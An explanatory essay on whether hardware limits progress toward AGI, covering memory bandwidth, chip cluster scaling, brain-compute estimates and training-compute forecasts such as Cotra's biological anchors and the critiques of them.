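A chip running a language model does few operations for each byte it fetches from memory. To produce one token (a short word or part of a word), it fetches each weight and uses it for one multiplication and one addition. A 16-bit weight takes up two bytes, so the chip does one operation per byte. An H100 could do 295 operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte, so its arithmetic circuits are idle more than 99% of the time.

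Companies deal with this by serving many users at once, so that one fetch of the weights works for all of them. With about 300 users, the memory and the arithmetic circuits would be equally busy. But the chip also has to fetch a separate record of each user's conversation, called the key-value cache. Dettmers considers moving these caches efficiently one of the most important problems in AI infrastructure.

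Serving users together also doesn't give any of them a faster answer. In StationLM's *Reiner Pope*, an interview transcript, the head of a chip start-up points out that each pass through a model takes at least as long as reading all of its weights from memory. An H100 takes 24 milliseconds to read its full 80 GB of memory, so a model that fills it can make only about 42 passes a second, each normally yielding one token. Developers can split the model across more chips so that each has less to read, but then the chips have to exchange results.

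### Heat, distance and large clusters

In his 2020 comment, Dettmers listed several other limits. Nobody can build structures smaller than atoms, and printing errors become more likely as structures shrink. A surface can shed only so much heat, and signals can't travel faster than light.

Heat is the main reason engineers can't pack silicon as densely as brain tissue. An H100 produces up to 700 watts of heat from about eight square centimetres of silicon. Stacking ten of these layers would shorten the distances between transistors, but ten times as much heat would have to leave through the same top surface. A brain can be a solid block because it spreads about 20 watts through more than a litre of tissue.

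Dettmers added that even with perfect cooling, nobody could manufacture such a stack. If each layer comes out right 95% of the time, and one bad layer ruins the stack, only 60% of ten-layer stacks work. He said memory with just a few extra layers was already almost uneconomic for this reason.

These limits apply to how much computation fits into a given space. An AI system doesn't have to fit inside a skull, so the natural reply is to use more chips. Dettmers's answer is that networks of chips scale badly. When N chips train a model together, each one processes its share of the examples, and then they all exchange their proposed changes to the weights. The time for one training step is roughly

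t = C/N + m(N)

where C is the time one chip would need to do all the arithmetic and m(N) is the time the exchange takes. Adding chips shrinks the first term but not the second, which may grow. Past some number of chips, the whole cluster gets slower. Dettmers reported that doubling the number of GPUs sometimes doubled the training time.

He expected new kinds of network to raise that limit by a factor of 10 to 100. One kind, the mixture of experts, divides a model into many sub-networks and sends each token to only a few of them. The experts sit on different chips, so tokens must constantly move between chips. Pope says that one rack of closely linked chips therefore sets the size of a layer of experts, which has encouraged manufacturers to link more and more chips together.

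The speed of signals sets another limit, because training happens in sequence. Each step passes signals forward through every layer and errors back, and must finish before the next can begin. Developers can process more text in each step, but beyond a certain amount, the critical batch size, the extra text helps less and less. Larger models therefore need more steps, and the delays add up. Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* estimates that these delays would cap training runs on modern GPU systems at between 3 × 10^30 and 10^32 FLOP.

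This limit is a long way off. xAI trained its Grok 3 model on about 100,000 H100s, which perform roughly 3 × 10^26 FLOP in three months if they run at 40% of their capacity. The lower end of Epoch AI's range is 10,000 times higher. A cluster 10,000 times the size of xAI's would draw 700 gigawatts for its chips alone, more than the United States generates on average, so developers would run out of electricity long before they reached the limit.

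In 2020 Dettmers thought that "two orders of magnitude of additional capability" were realistic. A commenter on *Comments on The Singularity Is Nowhere Near* found this shocking, because machines could already perform 10^18 FLOP/s, a thousandth of the 10^21 that Dettmers estimated for the brain. Two more orders of magnitude would bring them to 10^20. The combined peak speed of 100,000 H100s is already about 10^20, and a million would have a peak speed of about 10^21. Peak speed doesn't account for the time that chips spend waiting for data, so this doesn't prove that a cluster could do a brain's work. But even if 10^21 is right, a larger cluster could close the remaining gap unless communication between the chips prevents it.

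### Why Dettmers expects scaling to stop

Dettmers says GPUs reached their best performance per cost around 2018 and that manufacturers have since added features that each help only once. His list includes:

- lower precision, which stores each number in 16, then 8, then 4 bits
- Tensor Cores, circuits that do nothing but multiply small matrices
- high-bandwidth memory, which stacks memory chips next to the processor
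- hardware that moves blocks of data without occupying the arithmetic circuits.

Lower numerical precision is the clearest example of a gain that runs out. Halving the bits per number lets a chip fetch twice as many numbers per second, but a number can't have less than one bit, and models become less accurate well before that. Dettmers researched this subject, and manufacturers have adopted his findings. He says any further change would save memory but reduce speed, or the reverse. He left the field in 2024 to work on coding agents, partly because he saw diminishing returns.

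He expects improvements to whole racks and data centres to run out in 2026 or 2027. He also considers the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, close to the physical optimum. It alternates between processing each token by itself and gathering information from distant tokens, and he thinks it does both in about the simplest way possible.

The economic part of Dettmers's argument is that "linear progress needs exponential resources". Suppose that each equal step in a model's ability takes ten times as much computation as the last. If chips become ten times cheaper between steps, each step costs the same. If chips stop getting cheaper, a $1 billion step is followed by one that costs $10 billion and then one that costs $100 billion. Dettmers agrees that larger models perform better, but he argues that nobody will be able to keep paying for them.

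The principle is a generalisation from other fields, such as particle physics, where experiments cost billions and have mostly ruled theories out. It doesn't show how capable AI will be when the money runs out. Dettmers also concedes that better ideas could beat scale. He warns that new software could turn the big companies' hardware into a liability, and he points to Moonshot AI and Z.ai, two smaller Chinese developers that he says reached frontier performance with far fewer resources. His own team started work on SERA, a family of coding agents, with 32 GPUs. If results like these continue, compute isn't what holds AI back. But he argues that ideas have diminishing returns too, because most new ones refine old ones.

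His conclusion also depends on a broad definition of AGI that includes physical work. He argues that robots will have limited impact because data from the physical world is so expensive to collect. A system that could do every desk job would not count as AGI under this definition, even if chips kept improving.

### How much of a chip developers use

Dan Fu answered Dettmers the same month in an essay called *Yes, AGI Can Happen*. His employer, the cloud computing company Together AI, summarised it in *Research POV* (2025). Fu argues that developers waste most of the capacity they already have. State-of-the-art training runs often use only about 20% of it, and systems answering users often use less than 10%.

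These percentages compare the arithmetic that a model's equations require each second with the chip's maximum speed. Time the chip spends waiting for data lowers the figure. For Llama 4 Behemoth, Meta reported 390 × 10^12 operations per second on each of 32,000 GPUs, which the forum writer Nesov identifies as H100s. An H100 can do about 2 × 10^15 operations per second with 8-bit numbers, so Meta used about 20% of each chip's capacity. Nesov puts the whole run at 5 × 10^25 FLOP, which would take 46 days at that speed, or 23 days at 40% of capacity.

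Meta's result looks worse than it was because 8-bit numbers double the H100's theoretical maximum speed. The same 390 × 10^12 operations per second would be about 40% of the chip's 16-bit maximum, so Meta got about as much useful work from each chip as a good 16-bit run would have. This supports Dettmers's complaint that new features add speed that memory and networks can't keep up with. It also supports Fu, because better software could reach some of the unused speed.

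Software can reduce the time a chip spends waiting for data by moving less of it. FlashAttention, which Fu worked on, is an example. Attention is the step in which a transformer gathers information from other tokens. The standard method writes a large table to main memory and reads it back. FlashAttention computes the same result in small blocks that fit in the chip's fast internal memory, so it never stores the full table.

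According to Together AI's summary, this kind of work could raise performance tenfold. For training, going from 20% to 100% of maximum speed would be a fivefold gain, and 4-bit numbers could also double that maximum. Nobody reaches 100%, so tenfold is optimistic for training, though systems that answer users have more room to improve. At the 2012 to 2018 growth rate, training compute would have used up a tenfold gain in about 11 months. The gains Fu describes would therefore delay Dettmers's limit but not remove it.

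In Sequoia Capital's *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis*, Patel, who founded the chip research firm, claims much larger gains from designing the model, its software and the chip together. He argues that this can turn a series of twofold improvements into a hundredfold one, which would take six or seven doublings. These gains don't transfer easily to other chips. Patel says that the Chinese company DeepSeek shaped its model's experts to suit NVIDIA's H100 generation, and that the model runs poorly on Google's chips as a result.

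Fu also argues that current models reflect the capabilities of older hardware. Developers had trained the models available in December 2025 on older chips, and had yet to show what clusters of more than 100,000 of the newest GPUs could do.

On The MAD Podcast in January 2026, the two men agreed that AI's importance depends on how useful it is and how widely it spreads through the economy. They also agreed that AI agents were already worth using if the user gave them clear context and checked their work. Fu said agents could help write GPU kernels, the low-level programs that control how a chip moves and processes data. If so, agents could help recover the unused capacity he describes.

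### Hardware and capability in 2026

The table above allows a rough test of Dettmers's claim that performance per cost peaked around 2018. From the V100 to the H100, arithmetic per dollar grew by a factor of about 2.6 and arithmetic per watt by about 3.4. Both figures are for 16-bit numbers, and both chips have Tensor Cores and high-bandwidth memory, so the gains didn't come from lowering precision or adding those features. But bytes fetched per dollar grew by a factor of only about 1.2. Dettmers's claim is therefore wrong for tasks limited by arithmetic but close to right for tasks limited by memory bandwidth.

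Chips have kept getting faster since then. NVIDIA's next generation, Blackwell, is about 2.5 times as fast as the H100, although each Blackwell chip contains two large pieces of silicon instead of one. In November 2026, NVIDIA announced on its *Data Center / Cloud* blog that a rack of its newer Vera Rubin chips had trained models up to twice as fast as Blackwell Ultra in MLPerf, an industry benchmark. That figure is the manufacturer's best case and doesn't account for price or power use.

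Independent comparisons have been less favorable to new hardware. In *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks*, Patel and Nishball (2025) examined cost, energy use and reliability as well as speed, using results from more than 2,000 H100s. They counted the new racks' unreliability as a cost and warned that the comparison with Blackwell was "not as simple as Nvidia would have you believe".

Memory chips, which Hassabis complained about, have also become scarce, and so has electrical equipment. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on the AI buildout* explains why the companies that make turbines, transformers and switchgear are slow to expand. A new factory pays for itself only if demand lasts 10 to 30 years, and these companies have low margins and lost money when earlier booms ended. Such shortages can hold AI back for years, but they support only the weak form of the hardware claim.

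Dettmers also suggested that Google's Gemini models might mark the start of a plateau. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, shows no sign of a plateau up to September 2026. Epoch estimated that the best score had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. The rise from 150 for OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 is about 16 points a year.

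This counts against his 2020 prediction that the field would hit its physical limits "within a couple of years" and that models would improve little afterwards. It is weaker evidence against the 2025 essay, whose deadline is December 2027. The index measures models' capabilities, not their cost, so it would also rise steadily if companies were paying exponentially more for each step. Better algorithms could produce the same rise with little improvement in hardware.

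### Whether intelligence depends on living tissue

Dettmers compares silicon with the brain on density and energy. A stronger, philosophical argument is that the brain is efficient because of what it is made of, so no machine made of other materials could do the same things with a practical amount of resources. Mazviita Chirimuuta gives a careful version of this argument in *Neuromorphic Computing and Practical Medium Dependence* (2026).

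Philosophers call a process medium independent if it can run on any suitable material. Morse code works equally well with flashes of light, sounds or marks on paper, because only the pattern of short and long signals matters. Many philosophers think that the same holds for thought. Chirimuuta considers this too abstract to be useful, because a process that could run on another material in principle might need a data centre the size of Asia. She therefore asks whether a system is *practically* medium independent, which requires two things:

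1. A formal description of the system exists that people could feasibly run on a fundamentally different material.
2. The description is rich enough to account for everything that the system is known to do.

She thinks that no description of the brain meets both conditions. Artificial neural networks run on silicon, but they leave out the brain's chemistry and reproduce only some of its abilities. A model that included every relevant molecule might reproduce them all, but it would take too much computation to run.

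Her main argument is that energy was scarce during evolution, so brains had to signal using as little of it as possible, and the most efficient way is to use every physical property the material offers. She compares this to signalling with your arm. If the only positions are up and down, each signal carries one bit. Using the whole range of angles lets the same arm convey much more, limited only by how well the other person can tell the angles apart. But a code that depends on angles is hard to transfer to something that doesn't bend like an arm.

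Digital computers, by contrast, treat a transistor's voltage as only 0 or 1, and engineers spend extra energy on fans and other measures to keep conditions such as temperature from affecting the result. This makes the computer programmable and its results precise, but it leaves most of the material's capacity for carrying information unused. Chirimuuta argues that brains could not have evolved with such waste. They do much of their signalling through local chemical reactions that use little energy, and reserve electrical spikes for fast messages over longer distances. She concludes that human-like AGI on digital hardware isn't feasible.

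The argument gives a good reason to expect that copying a brain's processes in silicon would take more resources than running them in cells, but it doesn't show that performing the brain's tasks in silicon would. Carlsmith's task-functional model can use different internal processes from the brain's, and silicon has useful properties that cells lack, such as signals that travel millions of times faster than nerve impulses.

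Neuroscientists also disagree about how much detail matters. Chirimuuta cites a study by Arkhipov and colleagues in which a very simplified model of part of the visual cortex performed surprisingly well compared with a more detailed one. If that result holds more widely, the chemistry may matter less for what the brain computes than she expects.

Her conclusion also covers only "human-like AGI", by which she means a system that has the full set of human capacities, including consciousness and understanding, and gets them by approximating the brain's own algorithms. She accepts that artificial neural networks might have, or already have, an "alien form of information processing" that we could choose to call intelligence. Her argument doesn't rule out a machine that does all human work in an alien way, which would be AGI in the ordinary sense.

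### Energy as a price and as a barrier

Chirimuuta quotes about 17 watts for a brain and 2 megawatts for a large computing cluster, a ratio of about 120,000. At the electricity price Byrnes used, ten cents per kilowatt-hour, the cluster costs $200 an hour to power and the brain about a sixth of a cent. A difference of this size makes machine intelligence more expensive but not impossible. A cluster can serve thousands of people at once, and $200 an hour is within the range of what skilled professionals charge.

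Simulating the brain's chemistry would take more energy. Chirimuuta says someone should estimate how much, to show whether the energy limit comes from current technology or something more fundamental. We can make a rough estimate from Dalrymple's ten changing quantities per synapse, which need about 10^17 updates a second in total.

If each update took one operation, 100 H100s could do the arithmetic. But each update also requires fetching a stored value. At one byte per value, the chips would have to read 10^17 bytes a second, which takes about 30,000 H100s. They would cost about $900 million and draw 21 megawatts, or $2,100 of electricity an hour. A large AI company could afford one such cluster, but it would be very expensive for a single artificial worker.

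Energy use becomes a barrier if the brain's abilities depend on much finer detail. A simulation 200,000 times more demanding, at about 2 × 10^22 updates a second, would need more electricity than the whole world generates. That figure is within the range that most participants in the brain emulation workshop gave for a faithful copy. Nobody knows how much of the brain's chemistry a simulation has to include, so it is unclear whether energy use would prevent one from running on today's chips or only make it more expensive.

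### Brain-inspired chips

Engineers have tried to reduce energy use by building chips that work more like brains, an approach called neuromorphic computing. Many of these chips keep memory next to the circuits that use it, so data travels shorter distances. Many also compute only when a spike arrives, which saves energy because most synapses are inactive at any moment.

Neuromorphic chips have fallen well short of the brain's efficiency. Chirimuuta reports that most designs use ordinary silicon technology and that this shortfall has pushed researchers towards new materials. Najem and colleagues, for example, built artificial membranes with channels like those in nerve cells. Other groups have used organic compounds to make artificial synapses that often need little power. But these devices tend to be slow, vary from one to the next, break down and lose what they have stored. The commenter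 who explained the von Neumann bottleneck was excited about neuromorphic chips around 2010 and, writing years later, still thought they were about a decade away.

Chirimuuta thinks these chips can't lead to human-like AGI because they copy the brain's electrical signals but leave out its chemistry. In her view, the only feasible route is to build with living cells, which is currently unrealistic. But she expects engineers to find principles in the brain that would make ordinary computers more efficient.

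Such principles could help most with fetching data, which took 30,000 chips in the chemistry estimate, while the arithmetic took only 100. A machine that stored each synapse's values beside the circuit that updates them would avoid nearly all of that fetching. It would still have to hold 10^15 bytes, and the fast memory that fits on a processor today is far too bulky for that. Memristors, components whose electrical resistance depends on the current that has passed through them, might eventually store the values in less space, if researchers can make them reliable enough to manufacture in such numbers.

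## What brains and evolution suggest about the cost of training

The estimates so far concern the cost of running a mind that has already learned what it knows. To turn them into a training cost, forecasters multiply the brain's computation per second by the time a person spends growing up and learning. A person is about 32 years old after 10^9 seconds, so with Carlsmith's best guess for the brain, the calculation is

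10^15 FLOP/s × 10^9 s = 10^24 FLOP

Published estimates put the training of OpenAI's GPT-4 (released in 2023) at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP and that of xAI's Grok 4 (2025) at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. By this estimate, training GPT-4 took about 20 times as much computation as a person's brain performs in its first three decades, and training Grok 4 took about 500 times as much. If the brain performs 10^21 FLOP/s, as Dettmers estimated, the same three decades take 10^30 FLOP, or 2,000 times as much as Grok 4's training.

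If the higher figure is right, no machine has had nearly as much computation as a child's brain performs, and a shortage of compute could explain why AGI doesn't exist yet. If the lower figure is right, developers passed that amount by 2023, and their models still couldn't do the full range of human cognitive work. Those models must then have used their computation less productively than a brain does, because of their learning algorithm, their design or their data. This would mean that compute limits progress only because current methods need so much of it, though scaling could still succeed if more compute made up for the inefficiency.

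Training Grok 4 took as much computation as a brain does in a human lifetime if the brain performs 5 × 10^17 FLOP/s. Carlsmith's main range for the brain is lower, at 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s, which would mean that the training took more computation than a lifetime.

### Cannell's cumulative-compute model

Jacob Cannell, who criticised Byrnes's memory estimates, built a general theory of intelligence on the lifetime calculation in 2022. He proposed that the abilities of a brain or a neural network depend mainly on

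P = C × T

where C is the computation in each cycle of learning and T is the number of cycles. P is therefore the total training compute. He worked it out for a mixture of animals and AI systems:

| System | Training compute (operations) |
|---|---|
| Honey bee | 10^17 |
| Lizard | 10^19 |
| AlphaGo (plays the board game Go) | 5 × 10^20 |
| Cat | 2 × 10^21 |
| Raven | 2 × 10^22 |
| VPT (plays the video game Minecraft) | 5 × 10^22 |
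| GPT-3 | 3 × 10^23 |
| Human | 10^25 |

His figure for humans is ten times higher than the one above because he thinks a GPU would need about 10^16 FLOP/s to do the brain's sparse calculations.

The animals rank in roughly the order most people would expect. Cannell concludes that the human brain is an ordinary primate brain, made larger and trained for longer, that crossed a threshold at which people could use language to pass on what they learned. The long-finned pilot whale is a difficult case, since it may have more than twice as many neurons in its cortex as a person. Cannell answers that the whale matures faster and has little to learn from and few chances to use tools in the open ocean.

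He used the growth of training compute to predict human-level AI between 2026 and 2032, and gave a 75% chance of AGI by the end of that period. He expected it to need some new algorithms, but thought that ideas were easy to come up with and that the hardware to test them was expensive. He therefore accepts that hardware holds general AI back, even though his estimate of the brain's computation is low.

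GPT-4 passed Cannell's compute figure for humans in 2023. This is consistent with his theory, because he treated compute as a limit on ability and expected the chance of AGI to rise gradually as projects went several orders of magnitude beyond the brain. But that makes the theory hard to test, since almost any arrival date in a wide range would fit it. The theory also applies only to "sufficiently flexible and efficient" networks, so it leaves open how much of an animal's or a machine's success comes from its design. The computers that secured the cryptocurrency Ethereum learned nothing, though Cannell estimates that they performed the equivalent of 5 × 10^28 operations.

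### A much higher estimate

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, also start from a human lifetime but estimate a cost 100,000 to 10 billion times higher than Cannell's. Ari Allyn-Feuer worked on AI at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders was an engineer at OpenAI, writing in a personal capacity. They wrote the paper for an Open Philanthropy contest.

They think the brain performs 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP/s. They multiply the usual estimate of 10^15 by 1,000 because the Hebrew University experiment needed about 1,000 artificial units to imitate one neuron. They multiply by another 100 because a neuron can fire about 100 times a second and, in their view, computes whether to fire each time, even when it stays silent. At that rate, the brain performs about 10^30 FLOP in thirty years.

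Their other calculation begins with an estimate by Cerebras, a chip company, that a network with as many connections as the brain would take 8 × 10^26 FLOP to train on about as much text as was used to train GPT-3. They multiply this by 1,000 for the complexity of neurons and by 10 because Cerebras had assumed that a network could do without 90% of its connections. They also multiply it by 10,000 to account for a person's experience. About a million nerve fibres carry signals to the brain, at perhaps 100 bits a second each. Over 30 years of 16-hour days, that adds up to 5 × 10^16 bits, or 10,000 times the 5 × 10^12 bits of text used for GPT-3. The result is 8 × 10^34 FLOP.

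The two results differ by a factor of 80,000, though both are for the same brain over the same lifetime. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders trust the higher one more, because it may account for the bottlenecks of real hardware. But it assumes that learning from a bit from the optic nerve takes as much computation as learning from a bit of text. This probably overstates the computation needed, because successive moments of vision are nearly identical. Their figure for the brain also shares the weaknesses, described earlier, of Dettmers's estimate and of estimates based on the Hebrew University network.

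At $2.50 an hour for an H100 doing 10^15 useful operations a second, training would cost between $700 billion and $70 quadrillion. Running the system would cost $250,000 to $2.5 million an hour. The contest asked about AI that could do nearly all valuable work at roughly human cost, which Allyn-Feuer and Sanders took to mean $25 an hour. Costs would therefore have to fall by about five orders of magnitude, and they gave this a 16% chance by 2043. After multiplying by nine other probabilities, including those of cheap robots and no major war, they put the chance of such AI by 2043 at 0.4%.

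They expected better chips to supply only one or two of the five orders of magnitude. If AGI at human cost did arrive by 2043, they were at least 99% sure it would be because the AGI needed far less compute than a brain. Their forecast therefore depends heavily on how far a machine can improve on the brain's efficiency, which they call "an entirely open question".

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also point out that learning takes time as well as computation. A cook improves by tasting one soufflé before making the next, and a faster computer doesn't shorten the baking time. An AGI that learned every job this way would need 20 to 30 years of training, however much hardware it had. Developers could have many copies practise at once and pool what they learn, but a hundred soufflés baked at once from the same bad recipe teach less than a hundred baked one after another, with the recipe corrected each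 time. They put the chance of finding a fast enough method by 2043 at 40%.

### Cotra's biological anchors

A baby's brain is the product of hundreds of millions of years of evolution, so a machine that lacks this inheritance might need much more training than one human lifetime provides. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, tried to allow for this in a 2020 report that became the best-known forecast of its kind. She estimated how much compute it would take to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She used six reference points from biology, or "anchors", and weighted each by how plausible she found it.

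| Anchor | Median training cost with 2020 methods (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% |

She reserved the remaining 10% for the possibility that all six were too low.

The lifetime anchor is the calculation at the start of this section. Cotra's median for it is 10,000 times higher than the raw figure of 10^24, partly because she expected early machines to learn less efficiently than brains.

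The evolution anchor is the total computation in every nervous system since the first neurons, as Epoch AI explains. Cotra counted only tiny worms because they vastly outnumber other animals. A population of about 10^21 worms, at 10^4 FLOP/s per worm over 10^16 seconds, gives 10^41 FLOP.

The three neural-network anchors suppose that the machine is about as large as a brain but learns the way current networks do. The cost is then

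training compute = F × H × D

F is the computation needed for each second of experience, which Cotra put at about 10^16 FLOP. D is the number of training examples, which grows with the number of adjustable weights in the network. H is the horizon, the amount of experience needed to tell whether a change has made the system better or worse. The horizon is very short when a network predicts the next word, because the right answer is available at once, but if it runs a company, the results of a decision might take years to appear. Cotra's short horizons last seconds to minutes, her medium ones hours to days, and her long ones months to years.

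The genome anchor uses the same formula for a network with only as many weights as the human genome has bytes, about 7.5 × 10^8. But its horizon is long, because a mutation's effect on reproduction is clear only after the animal has grown up and had offspring.

To estimate when transformative AI would arrive, Cotra forecast the price of computation, how much companies would spend on it, and how quickly better algorithms would reduce the amount needed for training. *Biological Anchors*, a 2022 essay on Scott Alexander's blog *Astral Codex Ten*, gives her results as a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

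### What the forecast got wrong

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, published on the same blog in 2026, reviews the forecast. By then, most forecasters who expected current methods to succeed predicted dates between the late 2020s and the 2040s. Cotra had moved her own forecast to 2040 in 2022. According to the retrospective, she correctly predicted that enormous data centres would drive progress, and she was nearly right about the growth in spending and in computation per dollar. Her main mistake, according to the same post, was underestimating algorithmic progress. She assumed that better methods would make each unit of compute about 30% more productive every year, while later data from Epoch AI put the figure at about 200%.

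Cotra had said she spent less time on this number than on any other part of the model. Her main evidence was one study of image recognition, in which the compute needed to match a 2012 network halved every 16 months, an improvement of nearly 70% a year. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers can't directly measure and optimise a system that nobody has built. According to the retrospective, the study was a poor guide because it tracked an old, easy task on which the large gains had already happened.

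The combined effect of more compute and better algorithms is called effective compute. Cotra's assumptions, and those in a 2023 update by her colleague Tom Davidson, implied that it would grow 3.6-fold a year, but the later data showed 10.7-fold growth. The mistake about algorithms explains about three-quarters of the difference on a logarithmic scale. Companies also increased the actual compute they used for training faster than expected, partly by running each training job for longer.

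In the model, the gap between GPT-3 and AGI is about twelve orders of magnitude. Growth of 3.6-fold a year would close it in 22 years, and growth of 10.7-fold a year would close it in 12. Cotra's median was later still because she expected growth to slow. When John Crox put the newer numbers into Davidson's model in 2025, its estimate for AGI moved to 2030.

The choice of anchor mattered much less. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports that the dates barely change if one drops every anchor except a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days, because the extremes on either side roughly cancel out. (It gives the evolution anchor as 10^45 FLOP, 10,000 times Cotra's figure, but this makes no difference to that result.)

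Some critics had noticed the weak point early. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist argued that the elaborate model mostly restated an assumption that chips would keep improving, and that its forecast for algorithms rested on a single paper. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, objected that Cotra had used single values instead of ranges for quantities such as algorithmic progress. This made her forecast too confident. It gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those many forecasters now consider most likely.

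David Schneider-Joseph, a reader, found a different problem, described in *Open Thread 422*. Cotra had judged the machines of 2020 to be about 2.5 orders of magnitude worse than the brain, and assumed algorithms would improve from there. She based the figure on comparisons such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves, which would have given much the same answer for the algorithms of 2000 or 2040. At 200% a year, 20 years of progress changes the compute required by a factor of more than three billion, so the model needed a starting point based on how good the algorithms of 2020 actually were.

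The later figures also allow a rough check on the anchors. If algorithms became three times as efficient every year from 2020, Grok 4's training was equivalent to about 10^29 FLOP with 2020 methods. That is ten times Cotra's lifetime anchor, which already includes her allowance for inefficient machines, and a hundredth of her short-horizon anchor. Grok 4's failure to reach AGI is therefore evidence against the lifetime anchor, but it is little evidence against the larger ones.

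The retrospective's favourable verdict on the method is provisional, because AGI didn't exist when Alexander wrote. A corrected model that gives a date of 2030 matches what forecasters believed at the time, but nobody yet knows whether they were right.

### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected the whole approach in a 2021 essay. He argued that brains and machines use computation so differently that knowing how much a brain uses doesn't let us predict when people will build AGI. He drew an analogy with energy. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would conclude that AGI should have arrived when engineers learned to supply a computer with 20 watts. The result depends on how a machine uses the power, and he thought the same was true of FLOP.

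This problem is obvious in the evolution anchor. Evolution works through mutation and selection, while engineers can calculate how to improve every weight in a network and think about what to try next. Counting the operations in animal nervous systems over evolutionary history therefore doesn't show how many of them a human designer could skip.

Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, replied that he used the anchors more to set a bound than to predict a date. He argued that if even a wasteful method would become affordable this century, AGI will probably arrive by the end of it, and a more efficient method would only bring it sooner. Yudkowsky had anticipated this answer and agreed that new ideas would probably reduce the computation needed below what the anchors implied. But he said that ignorance could also make the first version need far more computation than a brain,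 so the anchors aren't a reliable upper limit.

Yudkowsky expected AGI sooner than Cotra did because he thought people would look for a new approach if the existing one was going to take until the 2050s. So far, progress has come from scaling and refining the existing approach. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* says the one notable change since 2020, letting models do more computation before they answer, is too small to be the paradigm shift Yudkowsky had in mind. It concludes that he was probably right about the dates, but not for the reason he gave.

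His point about method still holds given this record. The parts of Cotra's model that worked best, such as the growth of spending and computing power, came from trends in industry. Those trends show how quickly effective compute is growing, but the corrected forecast also needs a target for how much is enough, and only the analogy with biology supplies one.

### Birds and aeroplanes

Opponents of short forecasts often make the reverse argument, that the brain is too complicated for engineers to match. Dettmers and Chirimuuta both appeal to its intricacy or efficiency. Kokotajlo, in *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*, replies with an imaginary debate set in the late 1800s. One side says birds are winged creatures that push themselves through the air, so people should be able to build winged machines that do the same. The other side objects that birds flap, while the proposed machines have fixed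 wings and propellers. It adds that a diagram of bones and muscles might be too crude to explain flight, if birds depend on air passing between their feathers or on tiny eddies that they sense and respond to.

Those differences were real, and aeroplanes flew anyway. Kokotajlo's explanation is that evolution tends to produce complicated, efficient and mysterious designs even when a simple, wasteful one would serve human purposes as well. We would therefore expect a brain to look complicated whether AGI is easy or hard to build:

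P(complicated brain | AGI is easy) ≈ P(complicated brain | AGI is hard)

An observation gives almost no reason to favour one hypothesis over another if it is equally likely under both. He says his own brain would look just as it does now even if a simple network ten times the size of a brain were enough for transformative AI.

The argument removes one reason for pessimism but doesn't show that AGI is easy. It also works best against the claim that the brain is too complex to match. The brain's efficiency could still matter if, as Byrnes thinks possible, engineers miss a principle behind it and have to use brute force. Kokotajlo thinks that extra brute force can make a design problem much easier, as a powerful engine does for an aeroplane, but this requires the hardware to be available. Researchers also still disagree about what would count as AGI, whereas aeroplane builders could tell at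 once whether a machine had left the ground.

Kokotajlo treats flight as weak evidence that the lifetime calculation is a reasonable guide. That view is hard to reconcile with GPT-4 and Grok 4 unless either the brain's computation is near the top of the published estimates or the lifetime figure is only a rough milestone that a machine may have to exceed by several orders of magnitude.

### Why people are so cheap to train

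*Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* gives the figures behind the gap between brains and language models mentioned earlier. A person takes about 20 years to become a competent engineer, so training a brain requires about 20 times as much computation as a year of its adult work. Karnofsky suggested that for AI the ratio might be several hundred million. Byrnes thinks Karnofsky extrapolated this figure from language models.

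GPT-3 falls between the two. It learned from 300 billion tokens, and training on a token takes about three times as much computation as producing one, because of backpropagation. If one token counts as a thought lasting 0.3 seconds, as Byrnes assumes elsewhere, GPT-3 would have to run for about 9,000 years to use as much computation as its training did. The ratio of training computation to running computation grows in forecasts like Cotra's because larger networks need more data. In her short-horizon anchor, training covers 10^15 seconds of experience, or about 30 million years.

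One explanation, which Byrnes attributes to the researcher Carl Shulman, is that people die too soon to finish their training. According to the Chinchilla scaling rule, which DeepMind researchers published in 2022, a language model makes the best use of its training compute when it reads about 20 tokens for each weight. If a brain has 10^14 weights and takes in a token every 0.3 seconds, it would need about 20 million years to reach that ratio. Early humans couldn't live that long, so evolution produced a large brain that gets very little training for its size.

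Byrnes sees some truth in this but doubts it is most of the answer, partly because he puts the brain's memory at no more than 100 GB. That is enough for 10^11 one-byte weights, for which the same rule would give about 20,000 years. This removes much of the gap, although a childhood is still a thousand times shorter. He also points out that people often stop improving at a skill long before they die, which would be odd if they were badly undertrained. And he sees no reason a rule for transformers should apply to the cortex, which learns differently.

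The commenter AI_WAIFU suggested to Byrnes that brains have far more connections than they need for what they know, and that this helps them learn from less data. A larger network takes more compute to run but may need fewer training examples, and both effects would lower the ratio of training compute to running compute. This fits Byrnes's later idea that brains need spare memory for tentative hypotheses.

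Evolution may also have done part of the training in advance. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders doubt that this matters much, because the genome holds only billions of bits, many of them repetitive, and so can't store the results of such an enormous computation. But finding even a short program can take a very long search, and the genome doesn't need to contain knowledge of the world if it describes an unusually good way of learning about it. Engineers might have to repeat some of that search, or they might find the method much faster by studying brains and thinking about the problem. Byrnes expects the second, accepting that evolution tuned the brain's learning algorithm but thinking that a small team of programmers could work out the necessary settings by trial and error.

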